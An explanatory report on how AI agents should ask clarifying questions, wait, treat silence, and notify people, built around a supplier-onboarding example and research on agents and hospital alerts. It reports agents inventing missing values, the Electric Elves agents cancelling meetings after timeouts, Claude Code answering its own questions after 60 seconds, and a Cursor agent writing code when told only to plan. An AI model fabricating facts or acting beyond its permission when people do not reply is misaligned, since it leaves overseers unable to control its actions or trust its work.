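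They scored both kinds of mistake. An agent that asks too little misses many of the gaps, and one that asks too much puts many questions that don't concern any gap. Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the share of gaps resolved and the share of relevant questions, is high only if both are high. An agent that resolved four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, only four of them relevant, would score just 14.5%. These are the results for the database tasks, where solving a task means succeeding in at least one of three attempts:

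| Model | Solved with all facts supplied | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps resolved by asking | Relevant questions | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |

The GPT models mainly erred by asking too few questions. Gemini resolved far more gaps, but almost two-thirds of its questions were irrelevant. All four models did worse on the programming tasks, solving between 1.3% and 9.4% of them when they had to ask. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best balance on the database tasks, but only 26.3% of its questions on the programming tasks were relevant. A company therefore can't assume that a model that asks good questions in one kind of work will do so in another.

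HiL-Bench measures the gap between what a model can do and what it does when facts are missing. Every one of its tasks has something missing, so none of them tests whether an agent goes ahead when it has no need to ask. *AgentAbstain* (2026) addresses this by pairing cases where the agent should stop with similar ones where it should act. Its review of earlier tests also describes two habits that would cause trouble in the supplier run. In one test, ten models asked too few questions, and the problem got worse as the conversation grew longer. In another, agents tended to invent missing values instead of asking for them, which for a supplier might mean a made-up tax number.

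People can also confidently give the agent false information, so *When and What to Ask* (2026) tests models with users who state mistaken facts as well as users who leave facts out. For example, a purchasing manager who wrongly believes that legal has approved the contract might tell the agent so. The agent can catch the error by checking the contract store before asking anyone.

Telling a model to ask more may not help much. In experiments reported in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), models given such instructions either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to bring out the missing fact. Training worked better. Li and colleagues rewarded a small model for choosing correctly between asking and answering, and for asking questions whose answers made the right result more likely. The trained model beat the best competing method on three tests,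 despite being smaller. Trinh and colleagues also trained a model, using a score based on Ask-F1. Both its questions and its results improved, and what it learned from one kind of task carried over to the other. Later models have probably improved too, but a company using a finished model can't retrain it as easily, which is another reason to keep the fixed triggers.

### Asking early and in batches

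An agent can ask a good question too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much an answer is worth at different points in a task. They removed information from the instructions for 84 tasks and supplied it after the agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the task normally needs. They reasoned that an answer loses value as more of the work comes to depend on the missing fact. If half of the actions so far depended on it, the answer can be worth at most half its value at the start.

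The clearest results came from short tasks that used several online tools. The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved in at least one of three attempts:

| When the information arrived | Goal was unclear | Source of data was missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the actions | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
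| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An explanation of the goal lost most of its value between 10% and 30% of the way through the run. Information about where to find the data helped less at first but lost value more gradually, perhaps because agents could find some of it by looking around. Wasted work also grew with delay. On simulated office tasks, the agent wasted none of its actions when the answer came 10% of the way through the run, but nearly 22% of them when it came 90% of the way through.

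These figures come from small groups of tasks, and the pattern was weaker on other tasks. Agents failed the office tasks so often that timing hardly affected the results. According to the paper's summary, an answer in the second half of a task is worse than no answer, but this didn't hold for repairing software. Agents with an unclear goal solved 71% of those tasks even when the explanation came after 90% of the actions, compared with 46% when it never came. A late question may still be worth asking, especially before a payment.

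When models decided for themselves whether to ask, they asked late or not at all. In 300 sessions on office tasks with missing information, GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first question came, on average, 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and halfway through for Claude. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier." That seems harsh because every task was missing information, although agents could finish some tasks without it. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 3% of sessions, compared with 11% for Claude, so asking more often was not enough for success.

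An agent can't ask all its questions at the start, because it hasn't yet found all the gaps. Trinh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it could only read the task description and ask questions. The supplier agent likewise can't ask about an odd clause in the supplier's draft before the draft arrives. It should look through whatever it can read without changing anything, ask about what remains unclear, and expect to have more questions later.

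Grouping questions also makes each one cheaper. A question to finance costs €75, of which €60 pays for the interruption and the delay. Five separate questions would cost €375, but five in one message would cost about €135, because the €60 is spent only once. Some questions are therefore worth asking only as part of a group. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent has chosen the wrong internal cost code, which would take €100 of work to correct. Asking would save €18 on average, which is too little to justify a separate €75 question but enough to justify adding a €15 question to a message the agent is sending anyway.

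In Anthropic's Plan Mode for Claude Code, the agent presents its whole plan before acting, and the user can edit and approve it in one go. Anthropic introduced this partly because people sometimes stop paying attention to repeated approval requests, and has found that users mostly want a say in the overall strategy. Reviewing the plan is a good time to catch an unclear goal, but approving it on day 1 can't settle questions that depend on later events.

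For the supplier run, the agent could send the purchasing manager its plan on day 1 and any questions about the goal, such as whether the company wants a single order or a lasting contract. After the supplier's papers arrive on day 4, it could send a second batch of questions about any gaps in them before it drafts the contract. Small questions can wait for the next batch if the agent can do other work in the meantime. If the supplier changes its bank details on day 12, the agent should hold the payment and tell finance that day, to leave more time for the check before the deadline.

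## What the agent should do while it waits for an answer

On day 12 the supplier emails new bank details. The agent holds the payment, asks finance to check the change, and hears nothing that day or the next. It is still waiting for legal's comments on the contract. On day 13 it has two open questions and eight days left before its permission to act runs out.

An agent in this position has six options, and it can combine most of them:

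| Option | In the supplier run | What speaks for it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Stop all work until finance replies | The agent can't build on a wrong guess | The whole run stands still |
| Continue with other parts | Finish the company-register searches | The wait costs little | The other work may depend on the answer after all |
| Take a reversible provisional step | Prepare the payment without sending it | Less remains to be done after the answer | Colleagues may take a draft for a decision |
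| Ask someone else | Write to the clerk's deputy in finance | An answer may come sooner | Few people have the right authority |
| Apply a timeout default | After two days, warn the purchasing manager that the payment may be late | The run behaves predictably | The default may not fit the case |
| Drop the task | Hand the open items to the purchasing manager and stop | Costs stop growing | Finished work may go to waste |

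The agent should usually start by continuing with other parts of the task. OpenAI's programming agent Codex now supports this. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026) describes how a question appears as a small marker on the user's screen while the agent keeps working, and the model receives the answer once the user sends it. The example question is whether something should remain backward-compatible, meaning that older programs can still work with it. If the agent keeps changing that same part of the program before the user replies, it has already guessed the answer. The supplier agent should therefore note which steps depend on each open question. The payment depends on finance's reply, and so does the contract if it quotes the account number.

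Stopping to wait makes sense when all the remaining work depends on the answer. Anthropic's documentation describes this approach for programs built on its agent software, with a saved session for long waits.

The purchasing manager might answer the question about the bank details within the hour, but only finance can settle it. It makes sense for the agent to drop the task once the result is no longer useful, for instance because the manager has found another supplier. The agent should then tell everyone still working on the task, or legal may spend an afternoon on a contract that is no longer needed.

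### The Electric Elves

Timeout defaults caused trouble long before language models. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes Electric Elves, a system of software agents at the University of Southern California. Ten members of a research group used it heavily between June and December 2000. Each had an agent called Friday, which rescheduled meetings when its user was late, volunteered its user to give presentations, and ordered lunch.

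The agent Friday found it hardest to judge whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The user generally knew better than the agent but might not reply, and the other attendees were left waiting in the meeting room in the meantime.

An early version learned from each user's past choices which decisions to make alone and which to hand over. After handing one over, it waited indefinitely, so colleagues wasted their time waiting for news that never came. The researchers then added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday decided for itself. In daily use this led to some expensive mistakes:

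- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from a few examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- One delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give, again after a timeout.

The study's reply times help explain why the five-minute limit worked so badly. Users at their desks took about five minutes to reply on average, users on a handheld device took an hour, and a decision about giving a presentation took two days. If the chance of a reply stays constant from minute to minute, a five-minute limit leaves time for about 63% of replies from a desk but only 8% from a handheld. Asking first therefore made little difference for users away from the office.

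The remedy was a planned sequence of handing over a decision, buying time and taking the decision back, which Scerri and colleagues call a transfer-of-control strategy. They write H(5)A for a plan in which the human has five minutes to decide before the agent does. D is an action that buys time, such as delaying the meeting by 15 minutes. Under the plan HDA, Friday asks its user, delays the meeting if no answer comes, and decides only if the user still hasn't answered by the end of the extra time.

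To compare plans, they calculated each one's expected utility:

EU = ∫ *P*(*t*) × [*Q*(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t*

Here *P*(*t*) describes how likely a decision is to come at time *t*, *Q*(*t*) is the expected quality of a decision by whoever is in charge at that time, and *W*(*t*) is the cost of having waited until then. Buying time lowers the later waiting costs but has a price of its own. The model gave these values, in arbitrary units:

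| Plan | Small meeting, user in the office | Large meeting, user away from the department |
|---|---|---|
| Decide alone | 14.8 | 14.6 |
| Ask and wait indefinitely | −277 | −2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Ask, then decide | 41.9 | 14.6 |
| Ask, delay the meeting, then decide | 42.05 | 7.7 |

The large negative number comes from assuming that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so only the ranking is very informative. Asking was well worth it for the small meeting. It didn't help for the large one, because the user was unlikely to answer in time and delaying many people made things worse. In general, gaining time helped most when the chance of a reply was neither very high nor very low, because extra time makes little difference when the user is about to answer anyway or can't answer at all.

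The version the group went on to use chose its plans with a Markov decision process, a method that considers what may happen after each action and picks the one with the best expected result. The system penalized each further delay of a meeting more than the last and ruled out a fourth, so it would choose one long delay over 50 short ones. Users could also set firm limits. Some barred their agents from moving meetings into the lunch hour, and some required the agent to leave certain decisions to the user.

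Over seven months the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half their meetings delayed, and the agents usually made at least half of those changes on their own. They never repeated the serious mistakes of the early version, and their remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes too soon. The group also stopped sending most of its emails about late meetings. But some users began arriving a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late.

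The researchers tested their system on themselves, without a control group. A badly timed meeting also does much less harm than a misdirected payment. The before-and-after comparison is still informative, because the same people used both versions and the early failures were obvious.

A complicated planner isn't always necessary. The group also used agents to choose presenters, where costs and reply times hardly varied, and three lines of code for "ask, then decide" did nearly as well as the full planner.

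The supplier agent could follow a similar plan for the bank details. It asks the clerk on day 12 and the clerk's deputy on day 14. On day 17 it asks the purchasing manager to extend the run and warn the supplier of a late payment. If finance still hasn't answered when the run's permission expires, the payment stays on hold. Friday's plans usually ended with the agent making the decision, but this one can't end that way because only finance may approve the payment.

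### A rule for how long to wait

A company can set many time limits with a simpler calculation. Suppose the agent has asked the purchasing manager which of two delivery schedules to propose to the supplier. If no answer comes, its fallback is to propose the company's usual schedule. Let *r* be the chance that the manager replies in the next hour, *G* the gain from the manager's decision over the fallback, and *c* the loss from another hour's delay.

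If the agent waits one more hour and then uses the fallback, it pays *c* for certain and gains *G* with probability *r*. It should therefore keep waiting while

*r* × *G* > *c*

Suppose another hour of waiting costs €10 and has a 25% chance of bringing a reply that would gain €100. The hour is worth €25 on average, which is more than it costs, so the agent waits. As the deadline approaches, the cost of delay may rise to €30 an hour. Waiting then loses €5 an hour on average, and the agent should propose the usual schedule.

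If the chance of a reply and the cost of waiting never changed, the agent would wait four hours on average, at a cost of €40, for a decision worth €100. It would never have a reason to give up, since each further hour would offer the same chance at the same cost. Scerri and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a more general model, in which an agent that has handed over a decision should take it back when the cost of delay starts to rise faster, when a reply becomes less likely, or when its own decision would be nearly as good as the person's.

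In practice, a reply becomes less likely the longer the agent waits, because silence is evidence that the person is away. Suppose there was a 20% chance at the start that the manager was on leave and wouldn't see the question. After seven hours without a reply, that chance has risen to about 65%. The chance of an answer in the next hour has fallen from 20% to about 9%, so waiting another hour is worth only €9. The agent should stop waiting, or ask whoever is standing in for the manager.

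An agent that looks only one hour ahead can also give up too early. If the manager goes home at 5 p.m., the chance of a reply before 6 p.m. is close to zero. But if there is an 80% chance that the manager will answer between 9 and 10 the next morning, and delay costs only €2 an hour overnight, waiting until 10 costs €34 for an expected gain of €80. The harness should therefore take people's working hours into account and compare whole plans, as the Electric Elves did.

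The rule also assumes that the fallback will still be available later and will lose no value beyond the hourly cost, which isn't true of an offer that expires at noon. In addition, *G* has to allow for the manager's mistakes, whereas the Electric Elves treated every human answer as correct. As with the decision to ask, the costs should include those to other people. A day's delay may cost the manufacturer nothing, but the supplier may be keeping a production line free for the order.

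### The dispute over Claude Code's 60-second timer

In July 2026 a badly chosen timeout default annoyed many programmers. Claude Code has a tool for asking the user multiple-choice questions. A release on July 1 added new controls for detecting an absent user, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.198* (2026). nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* reports that this release let the agent answer its own questions and continue after 60 seconds without user activity. Anthropic had not announced the change, and users shared an undocumented setting that turned it off. A complaint on GitHub drew 384 thumbs-up and 143 comments.

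Thariq, the Anthropic engineer who built the question tool, explained in an online discussion that he made the change after users told him questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs. Colleagues who tried the timer liked it, but he apologised for not making it optional and not listing it in the release notes.

Even some critics of the 60-second timeout recognised the problem it was meant to solve. One had left Claude to work for hours and come back to find that it had stopped early on to ask a question. But 60 seconds was too short for people who were still at their desks. *make claude code wait for your answer again* describes taking longer than that to choose lunch. Another user was looking up the answer in documentation on a second screen, and the agent had moved on by the time he turned back.

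Users also disagreed about what the questions were for. One defender of the timer pointed out that it applied to questions and not to permission prompts, which Claude Code handles separately. On that view, the headline about "auto-approved actions" overstates what happened. But some users had built their own approval steps out of the question tool, and others saw it as a last defence against malicious instructions hidden in a file or web page. Thariq had not designed it as a safety gate but acknowledged that some people used it as one. The safeguard his critics relied on was weak, because the model decides whether to ask a question at all.

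The waiting rule is also an argument against such a short timer. If an idle agent costs €10 an hour, a minute of waiting costs about 17 cents. A user who is reading the question may have a 10% chance of answering in the next minute, and if a correct choice saves €5 of rework, that minute is worth 50 cents. If the user has gone to bed, waiting for an answer could waste the whole night, but the agent can't distinguish these two cases from 60 seconds of inactivity.

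Anthropic withdrew the default within days. According to its release note, questions no longer continue automatically unless the user turns on a time limit. On July 5, Tsukuboshi (2026) explained the new setting in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*. Users can choose a limit of 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes, and the default is "never." The limit is set in the user's own settings, so a shared project can't turn it on for everyone working on it.

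Codex has a similar timer, but the model can attach it to an individual question. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026) explains that if the model fills in an optional time-limit field, the program showing the question may settle it when the time runs out. Mercer, a pen name used at the software vendor Aident, reports that as of July 31, OpenAI had not yet acted on users' request for a simple off switch. Telling the model to leave the field empty worked for some users but not others. A small script that deletes the field before the question appears was more reliable.

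Setting a separate timer for each question is reasonable, since the agent can wait less time for the user to choose a file name than to choose a database. But in this version the model sets the timer, so an agent that underestimates a decision's importance will also give the user too little time to make it.

Users of the code editor Cursor had run into a related fault. In *While planning, agent questions timing out resulted in agent writing code*, a forum user describes an agent that was supposed to only plan but started writing code after its questions expired. Cursor's staff called this a known issue and recommended answering before the timeout. A report from April 2026, *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, gives a likely cause. When a question expired, the agent received the same message as when the user clicked "Skip," so it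 couldn't tell an absent user from one who had chosen not to answer. In a later thread, *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, Cursor's staff said the company had removed the automatic skip.

### When silence may count as consent

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a standard that is meant to prevent the confusion in Cursor. People and agents share a workspace, where they exchange tasks and decisions as structured messages. A person can approve, reject or change an agent's work, pass it to someone else, or abstain, and each of these goes into a log that nobody can rewrite. The standard also requires that a deliberate "I should not decide this" look different from silence, a timeout or a failure.

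The supplier agent needs to distinguish an abstention from a missing reply because it should react differently to each. If a lawyer abstains because her brother works for the supplier, the agent should ask another lawyer at once. If she simply hasn't replied, waiting may be better. Shahid and colleagues published CHAP as a draft with two working implementations, which they consider ready for experiments and early pilots. CHAP can record that nobody answered, but the company still has to decide what the agent does next.

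The company can settle this by giving the questions a structure too. One user in the Claude Code discussion observed that the tool mixed requests for permission, missing information and preferences, which shouldn't share one time limit. In the supplier run, each question could state its type, who may answer it, and what will happen if nobody does:

| Question | Type | Who may answer | If nobody answers |
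|---|---|---|---|
| Should the agent file the supplier's papers by date or by subject? | Preference | Purchasing manager | After one working day, file them by date |
| Which warehouse will receive the parts? | Missing fact | Purchasing manager or warehouse staff | Leave the field empty, continue with the rest and ask again |
| Is the supplier's new clause acceptable? | Permission | Legal | Don't send the contract for signature; ask another lawyer after two days |
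| Are the new bank details correct? | Permission | Finance | Keep the payment on hold; ask the deputy after two days |

The agent can reasonably treat silence as an answer to the question about filing, but not to a question about a missing fact. If it fills in a likely warehouse, it has invented the answer. For the two questions about permission, the default has to leave things as they are.

Expected costs alone could lead the agent to pay the later €40,000 invoice without an answer. If 3% of changes to bank details are forged or mistaken, paying costs less on average than holding the payment. But a company that pays whenever finance doesn't answer gives forgers a reason to write on a Friday evening or just before a holiday. If this raises the share of bad changes above 4.8%, holding the payment becomes cheaper. Even at 3%, the agent has no authority to pay without finance's approval.

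Silence should therefore count as consent only when all of these conditions hold:

- The agent could have taken the step without asking, because it already lies within the scope of autonomy.
- The person agreed beforehand that the agent may go ahead if questions of this type get no answer.
- The question stated the default and the deadline.
- The person had a realistic chance to see it and reply.
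- Someone can still undo the step cheaply when the person returns, and no outsider will have suffered a loss by then.

Because of the first condition, an agent that gets no answer may stop waiting for advice only on something it was already allowed to do. Mercer makes a similar distinction for Codex. When the user is away, the agent may choose the narrowest option in research that changes nothing, but it must wait for explicit approval before it deletes anything, spends money, writes to outsiders or widens its task.

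To give people a realistic chance to reply, the agent should base its time limit on how quickly they usually answer. If a purchasing manager has a 25% chance of replying in any working hour, a limit of four working hours will expire before the reply arrives in 32% of cases. To bring that below 5%, the agent has to allow 11 working hours.

Some answers will still come too late. If the manager writes on day 15 that the papers should be filed by subject, the agent should treat this as a new instruction and re-sort them. The agent should record in the log that it first filed them by date because a deadline had passed, not because the manager had approved it. Otherwise someone who reads the log later, or the agent after a restart, could mistake the default for the manager's decision and apply it to the next supplier.

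## Whom to notify, when, and what to say

When the agent's question about the new bank details arrives on day 12, the accounts clerk in finance has other mail to read and knows almost nothing about the supplier run. A well-chosen time limit won't help if she overlooks the message or can't tell what the agent wants. She is more likely to overlook it if the agent writes too often. If the agent told the purchasing manager, finance and legal about each of its 60 consequential steps, it would send 180 messages in 21 days.

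### Four kinds of message

The agent can sort what it has to report by what the recipient should do with it:

| Kind | Example from the supplier run | Where it goes | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question that blocks work | Are the new bank details correct? | To one named person, in a system where that person can answer | Soon enough for the answer to be useful |
| Warning | The first payment may be late | To somebody who could still prevent it | While there is time to act |
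| Progress report | The supplier has sent all its papers | Into a weekly summary, and onto a page the manager can open at any time | On a fixed schedule |
| Log entry | The agent filed the registration papers | Into the log of the run | The agent sends nothing |

With this sorting, the run might produce five questions, two warnings and three weekly reports. Everything else goes into the log so that the company can reconstruct what happened if it has to.

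The wording has to show which kind of message it is. If the agent writes "The supplier has sent new bank details" when it means "Are these details correct?", the clerk may file the message while the agent waits for her answer.

An important question isn't always urgent. Suppose the bank needs two days to confirm an account, and finance then needs one day to approve the payment. To pay by 6 p.m. on day 21, the agent needs the clerk's answer by the end of day 18. On day 12 she has six days to answer, so an email or a task in the accounting system is enough. If neither she nor her deputy has answered by day 17, a phone call is reasonable. If the $20,000 had already gone to the wrong account, somebody would have to phone the bank within minutes, while it might still be able to stop the transfer.

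### Finding the right person

The person with the authority to decide may not know the relevant facts, or may be away. Only finance can approve the supplier's new bank details, but the purchasing manager talks to the supplier's sales staff and may have heard about the change. The agent can ask the manager and pass the answer on to finance.

*A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes a register where agents can look up people much as they look up software tools. Each person has a "Human Card" with an identifier, a profile, expertise tags, contact channels and current availability. An agent that needs help searches for an available person with the right tag.

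In their simulated example, an agent has to repair a checkout service that is leaking memory. It searches for an available person with the tag `kubernetes`, the system that runs the service, and finds Bob, a senior engineer. The agent can't tell which of two configuration files is in use, so it sends Bob a short Slack message with a button for each. Bob picks one. Before the agent restarts the service, he reviews the changes and approves them with another button. The software converts each click into a record of the question, the person and the decision.

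The example shows how the parts fit together, but Bob is the only person it mentions, so it doesn't test whether an agent would choose well among several. A card for the accounts clerk would need some fields that A2H doesn't have:

| Field | Entry for the accounts clerk | Part of A2H? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | `human://clerk.finance` | Yes |
| Profile | Name, accounts clerk, time zone | Yes |
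| Expertise | `bank_details`, `invoices` | Yes |
| Channels | Accounting system, email | Yes |
| Status | `AVAILABLE` | Yes |
| May decide | Whether a supplier's bank details are correct | No |
| Deputy | The second clerk in finance | No |
| May see | Contract, invoices, bank details | No |

The "may decide" field is necessary because A2H puts knowledge and authority in the same list. One of its sample cards lists the skill `python` next to the power `deployment_approval`. If the purchasing manager's card had the tag `bank_details` because the manager knows about them, a search for someone to approve bank details could return the manager.

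Searching only for people who are available can also select the wrong person. If the clerk is at lunch, the search skips her and returns whoever else has the tag. With six days to spare, the agent would do better to wait for her. It should first find everyone with the authority to decide, then choose among them based on their availability and the time left.

Liang and colleagues divide messages into requests for permission, clarification or information, and notifications that need no answer. The last type covers both warnings and progress reports, so a company would have to separate the two. When an agent asks for permission, A2H keeps the agent running while it checks for a reply. That suits an engineer who answers within minutes, but for a clerk who may take two days, the harness should save the run and stop the program.

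The "may see" field determines what goes into each message. The agent should write each version using only the facts its recipient may see, because if it writes one full version and then removes the sensitive parts, it may miss some. A preview on a locked phone or a post in a shared chat channel can also reach people who have no right to the information. For bank details, the notification should therefore contain only the subject and a link to the accounting system, where the clerk has to log in and should also answer.

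### Choosing the moment

An interruption can do serious harm beyond the time it takes. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) describes an airline crew in Detroit who were working through their preflight checklist when air traffic control called with new taxiing instructions. They never went back to the checklist, took off with the wing flaps in the wrong position, and crashed.

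To compare ways of interrupting people, McFarlane had 36 volunteers play a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch diplomats jumping from a building. Small matching puzzles interrupted them 80 times in each round of four and a half minutes. The game carried on out of sight while they solved a puzzle. He tried four methods:

- **Immediate:** the puzzle replaced the game at once.
- **Negotiated:** a brief flash announced the puzzle, and the player chose when to open it.
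- **Mediated:** the computer held puzzles back until few diplomats were in the air, unless too many puzzles had piled up.
- **Scheduled:** all waiting puzzles appeared together every 25 seconds.

No method was best at everything:

| Aim | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the game | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Accuracy on the puzzles | Any except immediate | Immediate |
| Solving puzzles promptly | Immediate | Scheduled or negotiated |
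| Solving all the puzzles | Immediate or mediated | Scheduled or negotiated |
| Players' preference | Negotiated or mediated | Immediate or scheduled |

McFarlane recommends letting people choose when to handle an interruption, unless small delays are critical. But only 17 of the 36 players liked this negotiated method best, and the rest split fairly evenly among the other three methods, so a company should probably let its staff change their notification settings.

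These results apply only partly to the supplier run. The puzzles took moments, while checking a change of bank details takes a quarter of an hour. McFarlane also cautions that this was not a field study and that the two tasks were unrelated. The basic trade-off should still hold, because people who can put off an interruption will sometimes put it off for too long. The clerk has six days, so she can safely choose when to respond, as long as the agent checks on day 14 whether she has answered.

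*Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) reports a longer experiment outside the laboratory. For two weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 237 people in India to receive their phone notifications as usual, once an hour, three times a day (at 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m.) or not at all. Anyone could still open an app to look for messages.

The group with three deliveries a day reported less stress, better concentration and higher productivity than the group with ordinary notifications, and unlocked their phones about a third less often. Hourly deliveries made almost no difference. People who received no notifications felt more anxious and didn't concentrate any better. Fitz and colleagues relied mostly on participants' own reports, and nearly a third of the people who started didn't complete enough surveys to count. The group with three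 deliveries also worried more about missing something important. Evidence on handling email in batches at work is mixed, according to *For whom and under what circumstances does email message batching work?*

The scheduled method did worst in the game experiment, while three deliveries a day helped phone users in the other. The results probably differ because players had to leave the game whenever a batch arrived and solve every puzzle in it before returning, whereas phone users could leave a batch unopened. For the supplier run, this suggests that the agent should deliver routine messages at predictable times and let people decide when to read them.

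There is less research on agents themselves, and it is newer. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people supervised agents on tasks with many steps. They finished 13.5% sooner when they confirmed intermediate steps than when they checked everything at the end, and 81% preferred confirming intermediate steps. Fewer interruptions aren't necessarily better, because a mistake that nobody notices until the end means more work to redo. However, this finding may not apply to the accounts clerk, who has other work to do, because the people in the study were there to supervise the agent.

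### Inboxes for waiting questions

Programming agents such as Codex show their questions on the screen of the person who started the job, so an accounts clerk who never opens that program won't see them. DBOS's *Human-in-the-Loop* shows how to build a shared inbox instead. Each run publishes its status and question, and a web page lists all the runs waiting for approval.

An inbox suits a purchasing manager who supervises twenty supplier runs, because it puts all the open questions in one place. But the manager has to remember to look, so urgent questions also need a message with a link. *Calm Agent* (2026) proposes a similar link for people who are busy with something else. The agent's requests lead to the same view of the task that the user can open at any time to check progress or change the goal, so someone who arrives through a notification sees the question in context.

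In the DBOS example, a run gets the status "denied" when nobody answers its request in time, as if a person had refused. The company should add a separate status for expired requests so that a manager looking at the list can tell them from refusals.

### What hospitals have learned about alerts

Hospitals have decades of experience with software that interrupts busy professionals. For example, when a doctor prescribes a drug that may react badly with another, an alert appears, and the doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of these alerts and estimated that clinicians override about 80% of them, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%.

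A high override rate may be due to unhelpful alerts rather than careless people. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which experts had examined several kinds of overridden alerts. Depending on the study, the experts considered between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. Often the alert gave the doctor nothing useful to do, because the patient had taken the drug before without trouble or the doctor already planned to monitor the effects.

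Too many alerts can also make people ignore the useful ones. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who had received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care such as vaccinations. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. At that rate, three extra reminders would cut acceptance by about two-thirds. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient.

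The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time. Repetition and clutter therefore seem to matter more than a heavy workload. The study was observational, so clinicians who received many reminders may have differed in other ways, although Ancker and colleagues accounted for how ill their patients were.

This is a reason for the supplier agent not to send the clerk the same reminder every morning. On day 14 it should ask her deputy and tell the clerk it has done so, which gives both of them new information. It should also combine related news. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant said doctors would appreciate a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back. The purchasing manager would probably also prefer a single message when the supplier's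 papers are complete, rather than one for each document.

*Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* cites earlier research that found alerts effective when they recommended an action at the moment of decision. The accounting system could do this by showing the agent's open question whenever somebody opens the supplier's record or prepares a payment to the supplier.

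The company should track how often each kind of message leads to action, but some messages are worth sending even if they rarely do. The clerk will find nothing wrong with most changes of bank details, but the loss she prevents by catching an occasional forgery justifies all the checks. A message that a document has arrived may lead to action just as rarely, but it prevents no such loss, so it can go into the weekly report.

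A doctor who sees a hospital alert usually knows the patient, but the clerk who gets an agent's message may never have heard of the supplier. Her situation is closer to that of a doctor who takes over another doctor's patients at a shift change.

### Explaining the work to someone who has not followed it

Hospitals call this transfer a handover, and the best-studied way to structure it is I-PASS. The letters stand for its five parts: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last part, the doctor taking over repeats back the main points.

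*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) tested I-PASS at nine children's hospital programmes in the United States and Canada. Researchers counted errors for six months before its introduction and six months afterwards, covering 10,740 admissions in total:

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Harm that better care could have prevented | 4.7 | 3.3 |
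| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. Unpreventable harm hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the patients simply had fewer complications in the second period. Spoken handovers still took roughly two and a half minutes per patient.

Besides introducing the list of headings, the hospitals gave doctors workshops and role-playing exercises, had senior doctors watch handovers and comment on them, and ran a publicity campaign. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine sites, but the study had no comparison group of hospitals that carried on as before, so it can't separate the effect of the headings from that of the training or of other changes over the same period. AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a US government review of later research, rates the evidence that I-PASS improves patient outcomes as moderately certain.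 Most of that evidence comes from teaching hospitals and from doctors handing over to other doctors.

The clerk isn't on the agent's team, so her case is more like a transfer from the emergency department to a ward. *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition* notes that there is less direct evidence for handovers between departments. It also warns that handover tools help only if people use them to communicate uncertainty that the receiver can act on, not just to complete a form.

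I-PASS is therefore better evidence for giving a message a fixed structure than for any particular set of headings. A request to someone who hasn't followed the run should include:

- **The decision:** what the person has to decide, and by when. This belongs in the subject line and the first sentence, because a phone may show nothing else.
- **The work so far:** what the agent has done, and what it has deliberately left alone.
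- **The evidence:** what the agent knows, where it learned it, and what it couldn't establish.
- **The options:** what the person can choose, and what the agent will do after each choice.
- **The default:** what will happen if nobody answers, and when.
- **What can be undone:** which choices the company can still reverse later, and until when.

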